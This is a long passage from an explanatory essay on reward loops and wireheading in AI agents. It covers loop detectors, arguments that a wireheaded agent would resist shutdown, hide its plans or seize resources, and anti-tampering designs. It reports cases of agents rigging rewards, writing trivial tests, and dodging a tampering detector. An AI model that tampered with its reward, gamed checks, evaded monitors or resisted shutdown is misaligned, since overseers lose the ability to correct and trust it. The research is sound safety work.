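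Spot checks work when a constant second measure would be impractical. Suppose a robot reports that every room is clean, and its owner inspects ten at random and finds four dirty. If the reports were right 95 percent of the time, four or more dirty rooms would turn up in only about one such inspection in a thousand. The owner has to choose the rooms, and the robot must not be able to predict the choice, because it could then keep those rooms clean.

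An independent measure also has to be independent of the fault. Two programs that read the same frozen camera will agree perfectly.

### Time and resources that memory can't account for

An agent that loses its memory every round can't count its rounds, but outside records or physical wear may show how long it has been running. The simplest measure is the time that has passed on an outside clock minus the time the agent's memory covers. Energy use, worn brushes, a motor's hour meter and a computing bill can also reveal the gap. If a robot remembers two hours of vacuuming but its motor has run for eighty, there are 78 hours of running that it doesn't remember.

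A gap usually has an ordinary explanation. The machine may have been switched off, charging or installing updates, or a program may have deleted old log files to save space. A gap is stronger evidence of a loop if its size is close to a whole number of identical rounds. The counter also has to keep its value through any reset.

Nobody seems to have tested this as a detector of memory loss. The *DeLoop* experiments come close, because the summaries acted as a partial loss of memory. In 32 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs, the model repeated only calls that a summary had already replaced. Its looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average than its other runs and used about 11,000 more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Extra actions and tokens alone are weak evidence, since hard tasks also require more of both.

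Howard suggests a related check for robots, which divides the energy or time a trip took by the planned amount and raises an alarm if the ratio stays well above 1. This would catch a robot that drives many more rounds than it planned, as well as a robot on an icy floor, which is the case Howard had in mind.

### Less new information in each round

A loop may produce less and less that is new without ever repeating a state exactly. *The Mirror Loop*, the study of models that repeatedly revise their own answers, measured this mainly by how much of the text changed from one round to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without outside evidence, the amount of change fell by 55 percent on average, but the models differed widely, with falls of 84 percent for Claude 3 Haiku, 59 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 37 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

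In arithmetic and coding tasks, where answers could be checked, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly over the rounds, so the models weren't simply settling on correct answers. In the runs with one outside check in round three, the text changed 28 percent more in round four than in round two. Part of that rise is expected, because a model changes its text more after receiving new material.

Bentley DeVilling, who wrote the paper, proposes a detector based on two other measures. It raises an alarm when the text's meaning, as measured by an embedding model, has barely changed over three rounds and fewer than about 5 percent of its three-word phrases are new. DeVilling planned to test it on 50 hand-labelled sequences and expected at least 85 percent of its alarms to be correct, but reports no results. The detector could miss many loops, since only 9 of the study's 24 unassisted GPT-4o-mini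 runs ever settled below 0.05 on the text-change measure, even though that model's average fell by more than half.

DeVilling warns that short, stable, correct answers would set off false alarms. Noise causes the opposite error, a missed loop. A detector that counted novelty would have rated Aslanides's two noise-watching agents as learning the most in the maze. To catch them, a monitor would have to measure how much each observation changes the agent's beliefs.

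### From failing in circles to succeeding by a corrupted measure

| Sign | Agent failing in circles | Agent scoring well by a corrupted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated states or calls | Common, and tested | Only if the agent has to keep acting |
| No outside progress | Yes | Yes, if the fault doesn't affect the outside measure |
| High, flat, predicted reward | No, reward is usually low | Often |
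| Reward above independent measures | Usually not, since both are low | Yes |
| Unexplained time or resource use | If memory is lost | If memory is lost |
| Less new information | Often | Often, unless the agent is watching noise |

Lack of outside progress is the only indirect sign that applies well across these cases, while repetition applies to some of them. Any record of the racing boat's position would show its laps, and the answers of Zhong's self-rating model would show the repeated phrase "full Band 10/10". But a robot that has written a 1 into its reward cell may have nothing left to do, and a coding model that edits a test file needs to do so only once per task, so neither looks stuck in its action log.

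The dustbin robot belongs in neither column, because it isn't failing by its own standard and its signal is accurate. Its reward would match a second camera's count of cleanings. Only someone who measured something else, such as the total dirt removed from the flat, would see the problem.

All the detectors were tested on agents that had no reason to hide their loops. An agent that valued its loop and knew about the monitor could escape exact matching by changing one word in each call. An outside measure of progress would be harder to evade, because the agent would have to do some of the work to satisfy it.

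### Can the agent run these checks itself?

The idea of an agent that notices it is stuck is older than language models. In the 2000s, the philosopher Michael Anderson and the computer scientist Donald Perlis proposed the metacognitive loop, a monitoring process that runs alongside an agent's ordinary reasoning. The agent first notes an anomaly, a mismatch between what it expected and what it observed. It then assesses how serious the mismatch is and what might have caused it. Finally, it guides itself to a response, such as ignoring the problem, trying something else, relearning or asking for help.

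Researchers added a monitor to agents that learned from reward in a small grid world, then moved the rewards partway through. When the rewards were unexpected, an agent with the monitor could explore more or discard what it had learned and start again. It recovered better than the same kind of agent without a monitor.

The monitor would help a robot at a locked door, because the robot expects the door to open and it doesn't. But the monitor starts only when an expectation fails, and a robot that has rigged its own reward gets what it expects at every step. For the monitor to start, a designer would have to give the robot expectations about something besides reward, such as how full its dustbin should be by the evening.

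An agent also needs a record of its actions to check itself for a loop. Chen, Singh and colleagues took 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to act and prepared two versions of its history, one with its latest call and the result, and one without. The model repeated that call 3.3 percent of the time when the history included it and 48.8 percent of the time when it did not.

Yet a record of past actions often did not prevent loops. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Summaries with an explicit list of past actions hardly helped, and one such format had a higher loop rate than ordinary summaries. A reminder sent whenever a detector fired left the loop rate at 59 percent, about the same as before. When the software blocked repeated calls and returned the old result with a warning, the model still proposed them in 71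 percent of tasks, compared with 70 percent before.

These agents had good reason to stop, since each wasted call used up part of a limited budget. So even an agent that has noticed a loop, or been told about one, may fail to find an alternative. An agent whose goal favours its loop lacks even that reason to stop.

An agent won't necessarily escape a loop by noticing its own uncertainty, either. *TIDE* compared the entropy of the models' choices inside and outside loops. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one action, and it was lower inside the loops. A self-check that looked for high uncertainty would therefore have missed the looping steps.

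An outside observer can keep a complete record, read counters that the agent can't reach and measure the work separately. The analysis can also be done after the run. *TIDE* calculated loop ratios for computer-use agents from runs that other people had recorded. But the observer may not know what the agent is trying to do, and could mistake a patrol robot that circles a building all night as intended for one stuck in a loop. The agent is sometimes the better judge of whether a repeat has a purpose. An observer who relies on the agent's own report of its score is no better placed than the agent to detect a loop.

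### One robot, several signs

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point whenever a room goes from dirty to clean. Its owner comes home at noon after ten and a half days away. The robot's log, which starts at midnight that day, lists 80 kitchen cleanings, one every nine minutes.

Exact matching finds no repeat in the log, because the time and battery level differ in every entry. Without those two fields, the same sequence of actions appears 80 times. The robot could be stuck in a loop, or it could still really be cleaning a very dirty kitchen. Its reward doesn't show which, since it has received one point every nine minutes, as it predicted.

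The dustbin contains 50 grams of dirt and nobody has emptied it, but 80 real loads of that size would weigh 4 kilograms. The robot has therefore made almost no progress on the owner's measure. The two main explanations are that it has been cleaning up the same dirt repeatedly, or that it has been feeding its scoring program stored pictures and cleaning nothing.

The vacuum motor's hour meter has gone up by 84 hours since the owner left. A real cleaning takes three minutes, so 80 of them would take four hours. A robot that was only replaying pictures would have had little reason to run the motor, so this robot has probably been vacuuming real dirt.

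The other 80 hours are missing from the log. At 160 rounds a day, the robot would vacuum for eight hours a day, so ten days would account for the missing 80. It has apparently been doing the same thing since the owner left. The robot may have lost its memory every midnight, or it may start a new log file each day. The owner can find out which by checking whether anything from yesterday is still in its memory.

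The owner can also test the explanations for the points by taking the 50 grams out of the dustbin and letting the robot carry on. If fresh dirt keeps arriving in the kitchen, or if the pictures are false, the points should continue at the same rate. If the robot has been tipping out its own dustbin, the points should stop until it finds new dirt.

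## Would an agent caught in a reward loop be harmless?

The owner who finds the robot vacuuming up its own dirt can switch it off. The loop has wasted some electricity and left the flat dirty, but it has hurt nobody. A much more capable agent would be this harmless only if it also let people switch it off.

### Wireheading as a brake

The hopeful view, that such an agent would be harmless, builds on Bach's half-joking "theorem", described earlier. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post that tries to put the case charitably, considers an AI that earns reward for smiles. The AI might turn the solar system into tiny smiley faces, but increasing its smile counter directly would be quicker and safer. If every catastrophic plan has a shortcut like this, a machine with a badly chosen goal will usually do little.

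The post also argues that people who expect catastrophe are inconsistent. They think it is very hard to give a machine the right goal, yet they expect Omohundro's chess machine to understand winning well enough not to tamper with its counter. If designers can make a machine understand winning that well, the post argues, they should also be able to make it understand "don't harm anyone". The likely reply is that designers would have many chances to get a safeguard wrong, and one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

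According to one forum argument, wireheading is a safeguard. An AI clever enough to hack its reward has no need to become cleverer, so it stops improving before it becomes dangerous. Research that makes AI systems uninterested in tampering with their reward would remove this safeguard, so moderate progress in AI safety could be more dangerous than very little progress.

A machine that only wireheads is useless to its builders, who would shut it down and try another design with that shortcut blocked. They would do this even without help from safety researchers. Wireheading might therefore delay a dangerous system, but each repair makes another delay less likely.

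### Wireheading as containment

A 2026 proposal would use wireheading deliberately, to contain an AI. It assumes that a capable system will notice that simulated rewards come faster and more reliably than real ones, and will choose to retreat into a simulation. The system must also undergo "temporal decoupling", the loss of its ability to represent a future. It could then no longer plan or protect itself, and people could confirm this by checking that it had stopped responding to a sequence of inputs.

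According to the proposal, an agent's experience of time probably can't collapse on current hardware, because a computer has a clock but no such experience. Corrupting the clock would crash the machine. Making the system care less about the future would leave it working step by step, so the check would fail. A high-reward loop would give it something valuable to protect. The proposal also discusses stretching the system's sense of time until one tick counts as a thousand years, but this would give it even more reason to protect the next tick.

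Another weakness of the check is that a system that had never decoupled could fake the sign by staying silent. The author considers the check impossible to fake because faking requires planning, which a decoupled system can't do, but a system that had never decoupled could still plan.

### Why a loop needs guarding

The case against the hopeful view has four steps:

1. An agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum still counts future rewards in its return.
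2. Those rewards arrive only while its hardware works and nobody repairs the signal.
3. People will probably switch off a machine that has stopped doing its job.
4. A plan that prevents this can therefore have a higher return than a plan that doesn't.

An agent caught in a reward loop could still be dangerous, and comparing it to a drug addict is misleading. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* points out that a heroin addict's thinking suffers, while an agent that short-circuits its sensors has no reason to become less capable. For example, an agent that had glued a photograph of a smiling person over its camera might eliminate anyone who could take the photograph down.

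In the Hear This Idea interview, the hosts object that changing a line of code is much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that changing the code isn't enough if the agent expects people to shut it down the next day. However easily the smile machine can rig its counter, it still has a reason to make sure that it stays on, because it would lose all later reward if it were shut down.

The agent would see no gain in editing its own predictions instead, so that it felt certain to survive. The looping robot described earlier valued its future at about 50 points because it risked being shut down. After the edit it would calculate 100, but it has to decide whether to make the edit using its present predictions. Those still give about 50, because the edit doesn't make anyone less likely to shut it down.

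Some agents might destroy themselves by accident. An agent that cares only about the current in its reward wire in the next moment might run a high voltage through itself. This could still be dangerous if the agent had already built a second machine to keep current flowing in that wire. The second machine might retrieve the burnt circuit boards from the rubbish and devote its resources to powering them.

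*Reward button alignment* considers an agent that wants a person to press its reward button. While it can't reach the button itself, it has a reason to do honest work. Its owner could offer a press for turning $100,000 into $1 billion, and wait a year to check for lawbreaking before pressing. Once the agent can take control, it might force people to press the button, drug them, or build a robot to press it. It would probably also want to remove anyone who could interfere. Its good behavior before it could take control would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterward.

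One reader objects that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. The reply is that people have many other drives that compete with the craving, whereas this plan would first remove the agent's other drives. An agent that kept some of them might guard its button less single-mindedly.

### Agents that can lose their own code

In the delusion-box setup described earlier, the agent could falsify its observations but could not die. Ring and Orseau then placed the agent's program inside its environment, which could read and rewrite it. They also defined a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program:

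$$u_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c_0$ is the original program and $c_t$ is the program at step $t$.

They compared this agent with a reward-seeking one in a special case where the environment can replace the reward-seeker's program with only one other, the "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action and makes the delusion box output 0. The reward-seeker can also falsify its reward while still observing the real world.

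As long as its own program runs, the best it can do is set the box to give a reward of 1. If the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. Therefore

$$r_t = 1 \iff c_{t-1} = c_0$$

The reward-seeker gets full reward exactly when its program has survived. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so their best behavior is the same. This result covers an agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way, but do not prove it.

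The result depends heavily on there being only two programs. If the environment could install a third that did nothing except keep the reward at 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by becoming that program, because survival matters to it only as a way to keep the reward coming. The survival agent would resist.

A survival agent doesn't have to attack anyone either, and it might be very timid. Ring and Orseau argue that it may stop exploring in some environments. Like the robot that never left its kitchen, it won't retest an action it believes would delete its program, even for one step.

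The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because using the box blinds them to threats. The goal-seeking agent might first make sure it can use the box safely. Ring and Orseau suggest it could do this by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but it has to keep learning about the world as well as survive.

### When a tiny risk is still worth removing

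Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeker would not only hide but also compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth, including what we need to survive. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an account of their argument in The Conversation, explains that more energy can always reduce the risk of damage to the agent's camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people.

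Cohen's example in the interview is an agent that could raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. The increase is only nine in ten million, but it is worth about eleven months of reward if failure means losing the whole million years and the agent doesn't discount later rewards. The agent has no reason to save energy unless its objective penalizes energy use, even if a person might think the effort wasteful.

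Of the six assumptions listed earlier, the fifth (that secure control is possible) and the sixth (that the agent could beat people who resist) matter most for the danger to people. The argument also assumes that the agent plans over a long period.

In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives a 15 percent chance that the fifth assumption fails for at least a tenth of extremely advanced agents whose developers did not try to avoid the problem. Cohen gives a 5 percent chance that the sixth fails for at least one in a hundred. Cohen chose these figures to favor optimists and still estimated at least a 39 percent chance that AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrives by 2070. All of these figures are personal judgements, not measurements.

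The sixth assumption is also close to a definition. Cohen calls an AI "dangerously advanced" if it could take over the world, and expects human-level AI to pose an existential threat only by helping to create something more advanced. The hopeful view is more plausible for an agent that can rig its reward but can't resist its owner. However, if such an agent can foresee becoming stronger, it has a reason to keep working and hide its plans until it does.

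### Planning horizon and the cost of protection

Suppose a robot has fixed its reward at 1 point per step but has a 1 percent chance at each step of permanent shutdown. Its future is worth

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the risk at each step. Thirty steps of work would cut that risk to 0.1 percent. The robot could stop collecting reward to do this work, or have another machine do it at no cost. The old risk remains until the work is finished.

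| Robot | Do nothing | Stop and build protection | Have another machine build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, γ = 0.9 | 9.17 | 0.31 | 9.20 |
| Long horizon, γ = 0.999 | 91 | 359 | 385 |

The short-horizon robot would lose almost all the reward it values by stopping to build. It would gain only about 0.02 points even from free help, so a small loss or risk would deter it. The long-horizon robot gains hundreds of points whether it stops to build or gets free help.

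Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly distinguishes AI systems that seek a high return on a single action from those that seek a high return over a whole episode. The first kind may be less likely to take over, even though both usually behave the same way. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose a design with a short horizon, in which the agent can't affect the outside world until it has received all the rewards it seeks.

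How much protection the long-horizon robot builds depends on how much reward it loses while building. Suppose every further 30 steps of work cuts the remaining risk by a factor of ten. If the robot has to stop collecting reward while it works, it will build three times and reach a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step. It won't build a fourth time, because that would reduce the value of its future from about 990 points to 969. If another machine can do the work without the robot losing any reward, the robot always gains from more protection.

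Cohen's argument for unlimited protection therefore holds only if the agent gains more from each improvement than it loses, which may not always be true. Cohen says that an agent already nearly certain of its reward would become wary of untried actions, such as taking apart its own computer. Fighting people over energy could also put the agent's reward at risk, so the same caution might lead it to leave them alone unless it was sure of winning.

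### Limited rewards and predicted shutdown

Limiting the reward at each step doesn't remove the motive. The robot above can get at most 1 point per step, but it can still increase the number of steps for which it expects to get that point. Limiting total utility could help more. If only the first 1,000 points counted, the robot would have no reason to protect its reward for a million years once it was sure it had received them.

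In a passage quoted in *Reward button alignment*, Nick Bostrom considers an AI that values secret number sequences, which its owner hands out as rewards. The first sequence gives the AI 99 percent of its maximum utility, the second gives 99 percent of what remains, and so on. If rebellion raised the risk of losing the first sequence from 1 to 2 percent, the expected loss would be 0.0099 of the maximum, while all later sequences together are worth only 0.01. Rebellion would therefore be worthwhile only if it raised the AI's chance of getting the later sequences from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Bostrom warns that the AI might not trust its owner to keep providing the sequences.

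Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a similar case for AI systems that value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such systems would often prefer a modest payment they are likely to receive to a rebellion that is less likely to succeed. But *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that one unlimited preference makes a whole set of preferences impossible to satisfy. An AI could have all the reward it wanted and still seek more resources for another goal.

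The agent also has no reason to prevent a threat unless it expects one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that wants that take few resources to satisfy become dangerous only when the best way to satisfy them is to escape the developers' control. A wireheaded robot that trusted its owner to leave it running would have less reason to resist that owner, though it might still guard against floods or power cuts.

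Cohen's essay describes an agent that always plans as if nobody will press its off-switch, so it has no reason to block the switch. But it could still foresee someone unplugging or bombing it, and might start a helper program to protect its reward. If people then pressed the switch, the helper could keep defending the reward channel after the agent's computer was off.

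## Which designs could keep an agent out of the loop?

Most proposed designs change how an agent scores its plans so that it gains nothing by entering a loop. A few give an agent already in a loop a way out.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

An ordinary reward-maximising agent can gain by installing a more generous reward function, because its future rewards depend on whichever function is running at the time. In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for agents that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts the future states that each plan would bring about, and scores them all with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues, who designed the map with rocks and diamonds, call this current-reward-function optimisation. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function at step $t$ and the agent is deciding at step $k$, the quantity it maximises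 changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

On that map, the program mistakenly starts out giving 1 point for each rock and taking away 1 for each diamond. With one diamond and two rocks, the agent's main plans compare like this:

| Plan | Reward it would receive per step | Score by its present function |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 |
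| Avoid the user and deliver the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid the user, switch the diamond number, deliver everything | 3 | 1 |

The ordinary agent chooses the third plan. The realistic agent described earlier, which judges by its present function, chooses the second, because switching the number doesn't change that function and the diamond still loses the agent a point. But it avoids the user, which keeps the designers' mistake in place.

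Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if it would always pursue its present reward function, whatever happens to the program. It has no reason to avoid the user, who stands on the direct route, so it walks past, receives the correction and then collects the diamond. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, and it may carry rocks into the goal area and later remove them.

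Neither version stops an agent from falsifying the input to its reward function. Suppose a cleaning robot uses a program to score its camera's pictures of the floor. Rewriting the program to give every picture a 1 would gain the robot nothing, because the camera would still show dirt, which the current program scores at 0. But taping a photo of a clean floor over the lens would still work, because the current program would score the photo at 1.

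A reward function could in principle check the robot's whole history and withhold reward if it had ever touched its lens. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed behavior reliably completes the task. But their proof uses a function that rewards only that behavior, and a designer who could write it could program the behavior directly.

### A test with learning agents

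*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, June 2026) describes a practical training method based on this idea. A learning agent's values can change with every experience, so the agent screens experiences before learning from them. When a reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction, the software trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and future value, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

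In one gridworld, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty square pays 5 extra points. The ordinary learner kept pressing that square while the box moved down, whereas the agent that screened its experiences pushed the box up. Screening agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each.

Screening may explain only part of the success. The researchers first trained each agent on experiences that contained no cheating. When they then froze the agent's reward estimates and removed the screening, it matched the ideal agent in five of the seven tasks. Without this early training, the screening agent in the box task cheated just like the ordinary one.

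As expected, the method also had trouble with false inputs. In a tomato-watering task, stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Screening prevented the agent from exploiting this only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket couldn't affect.

Comparing the agent before and after a single learning step did not work reliably either. By the time the agent's behavior changed, its estimates had already shifted in favor of the cheat. The comparison needs copies that have trained long enough to behave differently while the original agent's values stay fixed. Using such copies slowed training on the robot tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2.

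Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not stop a loop like the one in CoastRunners. If the agent has already learned to value hitting targets, an experience that leads it to hit more of them passes the test.

### Goals defined over a model of the world

A robot whose goal concerns the floor has no use for a photo of a clean one. To build such an agent, Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that it first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then score the states that the model infers. If $h$ is the agent's history and $z$ a possible state of the world, the score is

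$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\,u(z)$$

Suppose a clean floor scores 1, a dirty floor scores 0, and the robot estimates a 10 percent chance that the floor is clean. Taping a photo over the lens leaves its expected score at 0.1, because its history includes the taping and its model attributes the new picture to the tampering. Vacuuming might raise the expected score to 0.95.

Hibbard gives a small example with three hidden on-off variables that follow a regular pattern, except for a 1 percent chance of a slip at each step. The agent can observe two of them and earns a point for matching the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, as in a delusion box. If it overwrote them, it would miss the slips and its guesses would gradually become no better than chance, so it leaves them alone. In a world without slips, it would lose this reason to keep watching once it had learned the pattern.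 Hibbard argues from examples like this one and does not prove the result for agents in general.

It is difficult to make the goal refer to the right thing, because the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function can contain only a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent must later match to something in the model. The description might match nothing or several things. For the cleaning robot, "clean floor" might match "whatever makes the camera show a clean floor", and then the photo would satisfy the goal again.

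Even a correct match depends on the model's accuracy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that errors in the agent's model become errors in its utility function. Everitt and colleagues add that two models can record the same belief differently, for example by writing "90 percent clean, 10 percent dirty" as (0.9, 0.1) or as (0.1, 0.9). If retraining switches the robot from one format to the other, a utility function written for the old format will reward dirty floors. An agent that foresees this may resist retraining unless the designers update the function along with the model.

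### Learning the goal without rigging the evidence

The agent could also learn its goal. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a value learner, an agent that considers many possible utility functions and weights each by how well it fits the evidence. It judges a plan by the weights it expects to have afterwards, so it can plan to find out what someone wants. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* argues that such an agent can't wirehead in the traditional sense, because the rule that turns evidence into weights is part of the agent's definition and no physical act can change it.

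But the agent might still be able to manipulate the evidence. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess agent that uses its reward signal as evidence of what it should achieve. It considers two possible goals:

| Possible goal | Probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

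Suppose the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second goal fits a lost game with a reward of 1, so the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose and values this plan at 1. A neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers to lose and rig the sensor, even though it initially thought it was probably supposed to win.

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning prevents this by comparing two predictions. One, $B$, comes from the agent's knowledge of how the world and its sensors work. The other, $C$, comes from its beliefs about the goal. The agent may take an action only if, in every state $s$ the action could lead to, both give each reward $r$ the same probability:

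$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

If the agent loses the game with a rigged sensor, $B$ assigns a probability of 100 percent to a reward of 1, but $C$ assigns it only 1/3, so the agent is not allowed to take that action. It is allowed to lose without rigging the sensor, but the expected value of doing so is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so it prefers the neutral position.

The constraint still lets the agent learn. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. If you plan to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door, you already know what you will see, so you learn nothing about the fridge. Everitt and Hutter prove that under the constraint, an agent can't expect its choice of action to push its beliefs towards an easier goal, so the designer doesn't have to list every way of rigging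 a sensor.

The test used a toy world with 20 states, which paired each of five situations with four sensor conditions: accurate, reversed, stuck at the minimum of −3, or stuck at the maximum of 3. The ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent could usually choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

The proof and the experiment cover a single action followed by a single reward, so they don't show that the design would keep an agent out of a loop over many steps. The design also requires the two predictions to agree wherever the sensor is accurate. In the experiment, the researchers ensured this by using two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. An agent with a corrupted reward signal generally needs some trusted starting point of this kind. The constraint removes the incentive to rig a sensor but doesn't rule out every faulty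 sensor. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where the prediction is 0 under both goals.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Another way to protect the feedback is to separate it from the action that might corrupt it. Researchers at DeepMind, an AI company, tested this in a simulated 3D world (*REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). A program stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks in the room, and the agent reads the value from their positions. Pushing one block changes the agent's next reading, while moving the other changes all later readings too.

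*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces rewards with a supervisor's approval, a score for how good an action will be in the long run. Because the score already accounts for the future, the agent maximises only its current approval, with a discount factor of 0. At each step, it draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only about the scored action.

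Suppose a robot is equally likely to vacuum, which has a true approval of 0.8, or to push a block, which has a true approval of 0.1 but adds 5 points to the next reading. If the robot gets feedback on the action it takes, vacuuming scores 0.8 and pushing scores 5.1, so it learns to push. If it asks about a separately drawn action, pushing adds an average of 2.5 points to both answers:

$$\text{vacuum: } 0.8 + 2.5 = 3.3 \qquad\qquad \text{push: } 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6$$

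The difference is still 0.7, as it was without tampering, so the robot learns to vacuum.

In the main test, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each and could unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10, which ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10. They tried two learning methods for the approval agents: Q-learning and policy gradients.

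| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, not stored in the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

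The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is probably close to how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary reward came with short-sighted approval, before the researchers added decoupling.

Detecting and punishing tampering worked badly. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the blocks and nudge each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

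The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises the scores of all actions equally. It fails if an action raises only its own score, for example if the robot persuades its owner that pushing blocks is useful. The supervisor must also accurately judge actions that the agent doesn't take. In the experiment, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and the agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than a person could supervise.

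### Short planning horizons

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied the short-sighted part of this approach to language models. It rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, but not for the later rewards themselves. At each step, the agent therefore has a reason to influence its current reward and approval, but no reason to set up a hack that raises later rewards.

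In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a coding problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so a trivial program could pass. Its training reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't written. The short-sighted method led to lower training reward but much better programs. In a gridworld, ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera to score twice, and the short-sighted method prevented this.

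A short horizon would also break the dustbin loop. Emptying the dustbin onto the floor brings no reward at that step, so a robot that ignores later rewards has no reason to do it unless its overseer approves. But if every step of a loop brings a reward, the robot has no reason to leave. In REALab, the agents that learned from approval of their own actions mostly gathered apples as intended, but when their route took them next to a block, they picked it up and carried it around.

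Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent single-step hacks, and that multi-step hacks can return if approval depends on outcomes. It also keeps an agent from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. They compare such plans to a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Because the method excludes such plans, they did not recommend it for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought posed limited risks.

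### Curiosity as a way out and as a trap

An agent that earns reward for gaining knowledge has a reason to leave a loop once it can learn nothing more there. A robot that has emptied its dustbin 400 times learns almost nothing from the next round, so even a small bonus for new information might send it to another room. But if the bonus shrinks as the flat becomes familiar and the loop still gives the most reward, the robot will eventually go back.

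Curiosity can also create a loop. Suppose a robot gets a bonus for surprise, measured as $-\log_2 p$, where $p is the probability it gave to what it then saw. Even after the robot has learned that a television switches at random among 16 equally likely channels, every switch still gives it 4 bits of surprise. If a new room gives 20 bits on the first visit and nothing afterwards, ten rooms give 200 bits, and the television passes that after 50 switches.

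In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put this noisy television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents earned a reward for reaching the goal and a curiosity bonus for failing to predict what would happen next. The television slowed their learning drastically but did not trap all of them permanently, since some eventually learned to reach the goal reliably.

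A better bonus measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Once the robot knows the odds for each channel, it learns nothing from switching again. Of Aslanides's three knowledge-seeking agents, only the one that used this measure kept exploring. The measure is harder to calculate for a large neural network, and a network that can't represent the odds correctly may keep adjusting its beliefs without ever learning the odds.

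### Doubt about the goal, and a button for someone else

On the map with rocks and diamonds, an agent that is unsure of its goal but wants to follow the designers' true intention goes to the user as soon as it can, provided it trusts the user. Everitt and colleagues warn that it may want information about its goal so much that it forcefully interrogates the user. The designer also has to supply the agent's assumptions about how people's corrections relate to what they want. If these assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative and stay in its loop.

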